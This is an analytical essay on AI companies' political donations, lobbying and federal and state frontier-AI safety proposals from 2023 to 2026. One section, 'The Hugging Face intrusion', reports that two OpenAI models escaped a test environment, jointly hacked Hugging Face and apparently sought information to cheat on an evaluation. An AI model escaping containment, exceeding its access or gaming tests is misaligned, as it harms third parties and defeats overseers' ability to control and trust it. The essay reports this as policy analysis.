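This restriction limits election spending less than it seems to. If a group plans to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections, and Anthropic pays for the education, the group can put all of its other donors' money into elections. Tax law strengthens this effect because a nonprofit of this type may not have electoral politics as its primary activity, so a bigger education budget allows a bigger political one. Bloomberg described the Democratic arm of Public First Action as "backed by Anthropic" when it spent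 $450,000 on Bores in February.

Dario Amodei's personal donation had no such restriction. He gave $1 million in May to the super PAC Public First, which can use it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Can it pay for election advertisements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
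| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal | Yes |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | Personal | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Personal | Yes |
| Meta | Two super PACs for state contests | $65 million planned | The company's | Yes |

Anthropic has commercial reasons to like this agenda. Transparency rules like those Amodei proposed in 2025 would cost it little, and export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. A reputation for safety may also help it win customers and recruit researchers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes the company among a small group of AI donors that had given more than $180 million before the midterms to secure policies they preferred.

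Self-interest explains support for transparency rules better than support for stricter rules. In July Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, so it was paying to promote rules that could go beyond its existing practice. It was also more open than OpenAI's president about what its money was for, since it announced both gifts and gave its reasons. But neither Public First Action nor Build American AI has to name its donors. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

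### The subpoenas

OpenAI has also put legal pressure on groups that wanted stricter rules. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the company. They included Encode, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Johnston's Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the dispute public in October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill, including those to California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin called this intimidation. He said Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to frighten critics while the legislature was still considering the bill.

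Kwon replied for OpenAI that the subpoenas were an ordinary part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He denied that the subpoenas were meant to punish support for SB 53, which he said OpenAI had not opposed.

Kwon's explanation is a good reason to ask about Musk, since a company may reasonably want to know whether its opponent in court is paying critics who appear independent. But it doesn't explain well why OpenAI demanded an advocate's messages to legislators about a safety bill, because the company could have asked about Musk's money and contacts without requesting those messages. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking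 his career by saying so.

OpenAI's subpoenas could discourage advocacy even if its lawyers were thinking only about Musk. A broad demand costs a large company very little, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and may hesitate before its next campaign. The evidence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI set out to intimidate Encode, since lawyers often ask for more than they need and expect the other side to object.

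### What lobbying totals can show

Companies that lobby the federal government must disclose how much they spend on it. According to these disclosures, the two AI start-ups' spending rose steeply from a very low base in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2023 | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
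| Meta | About $19 million | About $24 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending grew almost sevenfold but was still less than a tenth of Meta's. Meta's total includes lobbying on many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and children's safety, and does not list them separately. The Brockmans' single donation in 2025 was about 14 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024.

The reports do not break spending down by bill, so the totals cannot show whether a company spent its money asking for a safety rule or trying to stop one. The totals also exclude state lobbying, so OpenAI's federal figure for 2024 does not include its work against SB 1047 in Sacramento. Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, so Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, probably the most influential thing any AI company said to Congress that year, may have added nothing to OpenAI's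 total.

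## OpenAI's 2026 proposals for mandatory national rules

In the first week of June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress make model testing compulsory. In 2025 it had proposed voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state safety laws. The new proposal appeared in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, which the company announced a day later in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). That same week, Altman was meeting congressional leaders, and two members of the House released a 269-page draft AI bill. President Trump had recently issued an order on voluntary model testing.

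### What the blueprint would require

OpenAI did not suggest a threshold for computing power, spending or revenue, so it is unclear which companies the law would cover. The testing rule would apply to "the most capable frontier models" and the audit rule to large frontier developers. The number of companies would be small in any case, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

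These developers would have to assess their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They would have to publish a safety framework and reports on how they applied it, protect unreleased weights from theft, and not retaliate against employees who raised credible concerns. An independent auditor would check their compliance once a year. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, but only those "involving deployed models", a limit that became important within weeks.

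Most of this came from state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already required published safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 added audits. The new part was federal testing. Congress would first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

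OpenAI did not say who would decide that CAISI was ready. If the agency were short of money, it could stay unready for years, and the testing duty would not begin. The Institute for Security and Technology worries that state laws could be displaced before testing is ready, because Congress can act quickly, while test methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. OpenAI partly guarded against this problem by writing that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but a framework could be in place once a president signs it, long before CAISI can test anything.

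Even so, OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2025, on liability as well as testing. In 2025 it wanted liability protections as part of the deal, but in the blueprint it wrote that the law should contain no "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility.

### Whether a failed evaluation would stop a release

CAISI would evaluate models and recommend mitigations, but OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The company repeated the point in its policy newsletter, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*.

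If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would tell the developer what to fix. The developer would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but could then release the model unchanged. If CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to meet its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without a finding and without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up.

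The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests, but this appears to misread the later OpenAI post it reports on. In that post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) described such a gate as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI could waive that gate itself, and Lehane did not ask Congress to require one.

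A bad evaluation would still have some effect, because customers would read it and anyone the model later harmed could use the published government warning as strong evidence in a lawsuit. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. But that ban depends on whether an evaluation took place, so a model with a terrible result might still qualify.

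OpenAI argues against giving CAISI a veto over releases because the agency is young and should gain new powers gradually, along with the staff to exercise them. This worry is sensible, since in 2026 there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and an agency that blocked products based on immature tests would often be wrong. But OpenAI had already addressed the same problem for mandatory testing by proposing to delay it until CAISI was competent. It could also have proposed a veto that took effect once CAISI's tests were reliable.

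The arrangement also seems inconsistent with the blueprint's opening pages, where OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. The blueprint lets the company decide whether to release a dangerous model, which is about the most important decision such rules could govern.

Anthropic took the opposite position eight days later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* and an accompanying essay by Dario Amodei proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Even without the word "licence", this was much closer to Altman's 2023 request than OpenAI's own plan was.

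### How far the plan is from the 2023 licence

| | Altman's three-point plan, May 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | A new agency that issues and withdraws licences | CAISI, made permanent, which evaluates and advises |
| Testing | The model must pass specific tests before release | CAISI must evaluate the model before release, once it is able to |
| Who decides on release | The agency | The developer |
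| If the government has not finished | No licence, so no release | The developer may release the model |
| Outside experts | Check whether the model meets the stated thresholds | Audit compliance every year and assess models periodically |
| State law | Not discussed | Displaced on frontier safety once the federal framework exists |

In the terms used for the other proposals, this is mandatory evaluation without the power to block. It goes far beyond what OpenAI offered in 2025 and, in a few respects, beyond Altman's plan, which did not mention whistleblowers or the security of model weights. The periodic assessments would also cover the models a company uses internally and how well it monitors them, which a test before release would miss.

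Altman's earlier plan called for licensing models approaching AGI. By June 2026 OpenAI was reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems, so by Altman's reasoning the time for licences was getting close. However, the plan OpenAI published that month did not include them.

### Reverse federalism and Illinois

On 15 July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for reverse federalism, OpenAI's plan for states to pass matching laws that Congress would later adopt. In 2024, Kwon had objected to SB 1047 because he wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate frontier models. Lehane also preferred a national framework, but he treated state laws as the way to reach it.

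He credited California with establishing the duty to disclose, New York with showing that another state could adopt the same approach, and Illinois with adding independent verification of key disclosures. Illinois's contribution is the most substantial because its SB 315 requires an outside check on a developer's account of its own compliance, which California's SB 53 does not. However, an auditor who verifies a company's disclosures does not necessarily judge whether its safety plan is good, and a company could faithfully follow a weak plan.

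Lehane supported matching state laws and warned at length about laws that did not match. He wrote that states should guard against "mission creep" and should not take on major national security risks or highly technical reviews. If every state stops where the first three did, the early laws become an agreed upper limit on regulation without a vote in Congress. A state that wanted the power to block a dangerous model would have to depart from the matching laws.

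The strategy also requires the White House not to interfere, but the administration opposed a similar bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same thresholds as SB 53 and similar duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

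### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the models exploited a security vulnerability and were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, with no human involved.

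Altman had given the Senate almost this example in 2023, when he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". The intrusion also exposed a flaw in testing only before release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these models, because they had not been released to the public and the harm happened during the testing that such a rule would require. Testing whether a model can break out is dangerous if it can, so the law also has to address how securely the developer runs the test.

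OpenAI's June blueprint covered this poorly. CAISI's evaluation would have come too late, and the duty to report incidents applied to deployed models. The periodic assessments might have found the weakness in the test environment, but only if an assessor happened to examine it in time. SB 53 was not an obvious fit either. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the law, companies must generally report a loss of control when it leads to injuries or damage, so it is open to argument whether a company must report an intrusion that it contains quickly.

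On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, Lehane had asked the state to treat OpenAI as compliant because of its European and federal agreements. Signing those agreements would not have been enough to meet the standard OpenAI now proposed.

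The request addressed the gap that the intrusion had revealed. It also served OpenAI's interests, because a company that has just suffered an embarrassing failure looks better if it asks for the rule that would have applied to it. Legislators can judge the monitoring duty without deciding which reason mattered more to OpenAI.

### The September request to Congress

In his post of 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged it to act before it adjourned. He referred to the June blueprint for the details, so the federal evaluator would still be unable to block a release.

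Lehane's additions to the blueprint would require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that effective safeguards were in place. If a model got past another organisation's security during development or evaluation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. This clause matches what happened at Hugging Face, though Lehane did not name the company. It also removes the blueprint's restriction to deployed models.

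He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". In principle this goes further than a licence to release a model, because it would also apply to research. But he did not say which official would decide that development must stop, or what would happen to a company that continued. For now, OpenAI would apply its preparedness framework, an internal policy on catastrophic risks.

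Lehane endorsed four bills that had passed the California legislature:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors |
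| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards |

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, but he did not specify which. He said the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Newsom had signed two of the four bills by the time The Next Web reported on the post.

The explanation fits the summer's events. OpenAI had said in August that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and had paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. Its researchers had also found that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Together with the intrusion, these are good reasons to want outside assessors and better screening of DNA orders. They do not explain every bill on the list, since parental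 controls on chatbots were just as useful before Astra. For SB 1119, Lehane instead cited OpenAI's earlier work on youth safety.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 is its clearest change of position. Eight weeks earlier, Lehane had warned states against highly technical reviews, but under this bill California would decide who is qualified to conduct them. He acknowledged that OpenAI would prefer such assessments at the federal level, and said California could lead until Congress acted.

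He was less candid about SB 53. He listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025.

On 29 September OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in a voluntary accord with President Trump, a weaker measure than the mandatory rules it had proposed. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These promises are not legally binding. Three weeks before the accord, Lehane had written that the situation demanded more than voluntary commitments.

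### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

By then, Congress had been working on its own version for three months. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It combined frontier safety with cybersecurity, research and workforce programmes. Four other members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

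The draft Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development drew most of the opposition. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the freeze could displace all three state frontier laws, and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. They feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures it was not meant to cover.

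This was a reasonable fear, because the line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office itself named two California laws outside frontier safety that the freeze would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other is partly about watermarks on AI-generated content.

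The sponsors divided the package into 11 bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees at once. They reworked the safety provisions over seven weeks and narrowed the preemption. On 23 July, just after the intrusion became public, they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week and said that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

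The bill would have required developers to give the government information about their internal use of models. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model, and developers would have had to report such incidents within 72 hours whether or not they had released the model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the report would also have had to state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers would have had to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. OpenAI's blueprint, written seven weeks earlier, had nothing so specific.

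For the very largest developers, the bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The licensed assessor would have to report on this at least every six months. Gary Marcus asked for almost the same test in 2023, but he wanted developers to pass it before release, while the bill has the assessor apply it periodically and recommend corrections.

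The bill's emergency power only partly closes that gap. The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If an assessor concluded that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, but no catastrophe was imminent, the Secretary could not use this power, and the developer could keep the model on the market while it argued about corrections. Still, the bill gives the Secretary some power to stop a release, which the blueprint does not.

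The companies have been less clear about the bill than about regulation in general. In July, before the bill was introduced, Lehane called the Obernolte-Trahan proposals "a productive step forward" with many provisions worthy of support. In September he said he expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, but he did not single out the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had drafted its own bill.

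The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. But it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because some of the bill's requirements would not take effect immediately. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. They would have to retain a licensed assessor within a year of the government licensing the first one able to do the work, whenever that happened.

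### Trahan's switch to a floor

As introduced, the bill would limit how strict state rules on frontier safety could be. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the state laws that would remain in force, including laws that apply to everyone, rules for users of AI, protections for minors and rules on states' own purchases. This limit is much narrower than the June freeze, but it would stop a state from improving on SB 53, which OpenAI had asked California to do in August.

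In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaced the ceiling with a floor. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month and was considering going ahead without Obernolte.

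A federal floor would suit reverse federalism in one way, because states could keep raising the standard and Congress could catch up later. But it would not give OpenAI the single national framework that its blueprint describes, in which federal law overrides state rules on the same risks. Lehane said in September that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he was talking about the period before Congress acts, so his statement does not show whether OpenAI would accept a federal law that let California go further afterwards.

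The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group led by Matt Schruers, wants one standard across all 50 states. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure is based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, very few of which concern frontier safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied at the panel on 1 December that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, Keith reported. If Congress did that, it would matter much less whether federal law set a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

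The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has asked for more than OpenAI has. Its roadmap, published in November, would give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. They would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trahan may be able to write a stronger bill without Obernolte, but she would almost certainly need Republican support to enact it.

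### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the duties OpenAI wanted to add to SB 53 could create a regulatory "moat", because newcomers would struggle to pay for monitoring, specialist staff and review committees. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The Next Web adds that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on the September list, so a law would cost OpenAI little but require others to build a department.

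OpenAI's account of its new safeguards only partly supports this. The company said they used a meaningful amount of computing power and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is true, the rules it asked for would burden OpenAI too. But once it had adopted the safeguards, it would benefit from a law that put the same burden on its competitors. A company that cared only about safety would want the same law, since careless rivals would otherwise overtake it.

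Lehane replied in his September post that the requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from it. He also wrote that frontier safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act similarly say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that tying the rules to large AI spending leaves smaller innovators free to build.

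This answers the complaint about ordinary start-ups, and most of Kimura's "smaller upstarts" would also fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. It works less well for a serious challenger. The FRONTIER Act's audit rule would cover a developer of frontier models that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned just over $50 million in that time, which are roughly the finances of a young laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI.

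Such a laboratory could afford the audit, which would cost very little compared with $1 billion. Continuous monitoring of every training run might be a burden, but a model that can break into other companies' computers is no less dangerous when a newcomer runs it than when OpenAI does. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary. The danger to competition would be greater if an official had to approve each model, because a newcomer could wait months for permission while established products stayed on sale. OpenAI's 2026 plan avoids that problem by giving the official no power to refuse.

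## Sincere remedy or strategic positioning: the explanations tested

Kimura thought that OpenAI's 2026 proposals might be necessary and also protect its lead, and the same could be true of Altman's request for a licence in 2023. A chief executive who fears his own product could give the Senate the same testimony as one who wants to hinder his competitors, but the two would probably react differently to an actual bill. OpenAI's reactions to bills are therefore better evidence of its motives than its speeches are.

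### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that Altman was afraid of advanced AI and wanted the government to control it. Its best advocate is Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI who vouched for Altman's fears at the hearing. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, which draws on interviews with 18 people, Lapowsky reports that a former Biden administration official thought Anna Makanju "genuinely cared about AI safety". Makanju led OpenAI's policy work in 2023 and sat behind Altman as he testified. If sincere concern explains the request, OpenAI should have accepted binding rules on dangerous models even if they put it at some disadvantage, and pressed harder for them as the models improved.

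Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun suspected a commercial motive instead, and economists have a theory of how it would work. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because governments have the power, which companies usually lack, to keep newcomers out of a market. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman added that a firm can profit from a rule even if it has to pay for compliance itself. This happens when the rule raises competitors' costs enough that they lose customers or charge more, and the firm gains more from this than it spends. A company with this motive would favour rules that most burden small developers or those that release open models, and would dislike exemptions for them.

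AI is a promising industry for such a strategy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms they oversee, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant companies for help. But an incumbent cannot be sure that the agency it asks for will stay on its side. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the economic interests of doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, any of which might capture the regulator first.

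A company might also ask for regulation to earn goodwill and head off harsher rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees who accused Altman of opposing regulation whenever it was actually proposed, make the best case for this explanation. When Altman wrote in 2026 that society had to work through the democratic process, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objected that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn". That April he compared a set of OpenAI policy ideas to the New Deal, and critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company seeking goodwill would support regulation in general, oppose particular bills that would burden it, and endorse a law once it could no longer stop it.

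OpenAI's defence is that it has always wanted one national regulator. Jason Kwon put this case most fully in his letter against SB 1047. That preference would explain why the company could ask Congress to require licences and oppose a much weaker law in California. But a company that consistently wanted federal regulation should also have asked for strong federal rules every year, not just objected to state ones.

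Altman provides the best evidence for the last explanation, a change of mind. He told Schatz in 2025 that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned "how the world works". By then a new president had revoked Biden's reporting rules, DeepSeek had narrowed the American lead, and different people were running OpenAI's policy team. If Altman and OpenAI really changed their minds, their position should have been fairly consistent before those events and moved after them.

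### Bootleggers and Baptists

The explanations are not mutually exclusive. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described how moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. His example is a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support it for religious reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for the day. A politician can vote for the law, talk only about morality, and please both groups.

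Yandle thought that businesses often want protection through regulation more than relief from it. He cited the thirteenth-century London weavers who obtained a clause in Magna Carta setting a standard for all cloth woven in the realm. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour look to regulators to shield them from competitors, new technology and "losses that threaten profits and jobs". A well-drafted rule can protect them while the public believes it serves everyone.

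Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but one AI executive can have both groups' motives. Altman could have believed that advanced models might escape human control and also noticed that a licensing agency would be easier for OpenAI to deal with than for a start-up. He need not have been lying about either. People can also easily come to sincerely believe what is in their interest to believe, and the two motives are then hard for anyone, including them, to separate.

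Showing that a company would profit from a rule therefore does not refute the argument for it. Whether closing liquor shops on Sundays reduces drinking does not depend on how much bootleggers earn, and the same is true of whether a licence would stop a dangerous model. The commercial motive is a good reason to check the details of a company's proposal, especially who has to comply and who sets the tests.

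Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* also summarises the claim that regulations tend to emerge and last when both groups support them. SB 1047 had many Baptists behind it, including Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI employees, but the companies that supposedly stood to gain from AI regulation mostly opposed it. Anyone who regards OpenAI as a bootlegger has to explain why it opposed the bill.

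### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose that a safety law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and security staff, whatever its size. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the cost is

$20 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.1 percent of revenue.

For a company with $50 million in revenue, it is

$20 million ÷ $50 million = 40 percent of revenue.

The large company would hardly notice the expense, and the small one would probably close or sell itself. This is the strongest form of Ng's and LeCun's complaint.

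The large company still has to recover its $20 million. If it keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $40 million in new sales, which is 80 percent of what the small company was selling. Ruining one small competitor is therefore barely worth the cost. The strategy pays if the law removes many small competitors, or one that would have grown into a serious threat.

If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold SB 53 uses for its main duties, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $20 million. The law then slightly favours the small company. The smallest developer that must comply has revenue of $500 million and pays 4 percent of it. That is 40 times the large company's share, but few companies would close because of it.

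A threshold does create a problem for companies that have just crossed it. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million would spend the entire $20 million increase on compliance. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties. For a frontier developer, the cost of the model matters more, since $20 million is only 2 percent of a $1 billion training run.

Altman, Microsoft and the sponsors of SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all proposed thresholds that would exempt most small developers. This makes it much harder to argue that they meant to crush start-ups. The argument still has some force against a licence, because waiting for permission could cost a serious challenger far more than $20 million.

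### The cases side by side

The table covers OpenAI only. It leaves out the super PAC Leading the Future, because Greg Brockman gave his own money, not the company's.

| Case | What OpenAI asked for | Was a concrete text on offer? | What supporting it would have cost OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | To keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk class | Yes, a draft law | High-risk duties on products it was already selling | Lobbied for exemptions, then supported lighter duties for foundation models |
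| Senate hearing, May 2023 | A federal licence for models beyond GPT-4 | No | Very little at first | Asked for the licence, but left the agency out of its June letter |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Nothing specific on this text | An outline, not a bill | A licence for GPT-4 and more lawsuits | Position unclear |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Federal rules instead | Yes | Audits, possible fines and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Opposed the bill |
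| Federal preemption, 2025 | Relief from state safety laws in return for voluntary tests | Yes, a moratorium with no safety rule | Nothing, since it would have removed duties | Sought preemption, without endorsing the ten-year version |
| SB 53, 2025 | Credit for its European and federal agreements | Yes | Fairly little, given its European commitments | Lobbied against it, then welcomed parts of it after Newsom signed |
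| Federal and California rules, 2026 | Mandatory federal tests without a veto, and a stricter SB 53 | Yes, the FRONTIER Act and four California bills | Monitoring, audits and outside assessors | Endorsed the four state bills, but not the FRONTIER Act by name |

Several facts fit every explanation, so they do not help to choose between them. Altman's exemption for GPT-4 would have suited a worried executive as well as a calculating one. OpenAI's complaints about a patchwork of state laws also fit every explanation, because any national company would prefer one set of rules to fifty.

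OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is much harder to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. The bill exempted nearly every start-up, and its rules on copies and modified versions of a model would have most affected Meta, which was giving away a competing product. A company that wanted to burden its rivals should have welcomed those rules. OpenAI might have been waiting for a federal licence that would hurt its rivals more, but Kwon did not ask for one.

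The events of 2025 count against the explanation that OpenAI steadily preferred a strong federal regulator. Cruz asked Altman about government approval in general, not approval by the states, and Altman called the heavy-handed version "disastrous". OpenAI then proposed that federal testing be voluntary. It had changed its position on whether there should be rules, though not on which government should make them. In August 2026 it asked California to toughen SB 53, which also fits badly with this explanation unless OpenAI regarded state law as a stopgap, as Lehane has since suggested.

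The change of mind explains 2025 well, but not everything before it. Altman's written answers to senators omitted the agency only five weeks after he had asked for it, and neither the president nor OpenAI's policy chief had changed in the meantime. The discrepancy is small, because he still supported licensing. Kwon's 2024 letter is harder to explain. None of the federal bills he praised in it included a licence, although Biden was still president and DeepSeek had not yet released R1.

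A desire for goodwill fits the overall pattern best. OpenAI asked for the most regulation when no bill existed and opposed the two Californian bills that would have bound it. But even this explanation fits its opposition to SB 53 poorly. The bill would have required little of OpenAI, and Anthropic won praise for endorsing it. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible could have endorsed it too. OpenAI seems to have cared more about avoiding state regulation, at least that year, than about how its opposition looked.

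The requests of August and September 2026 are the strongest evidence of sincere concern, because they followed a real failure and would have imposed real costs. But they also came when OpenAI most needed goodwill, so their timing fits either explanation. What OpenAI does later might show which is right. A company that wanted only to repair its reputation would lose interest in monitoring duties once people stopped talking about Hugging Face.

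OpenAI's refusal to give the federal evaluator a veto is the main evidence against sincere concern in 2026, since the company could have proposed a veto that took effect only when the agency was ready.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Public positions may also differ from what companies say in private meetings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, held in January and February 2024. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six people or groups from American civil society, and four from European and British think tanks.

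The interviews were anonymous, which let the experts speak more freely. The first author showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked whether anything was missing and which mattered most in AI. Two other authors then separately classified the answers.

| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering lawmakers towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
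| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
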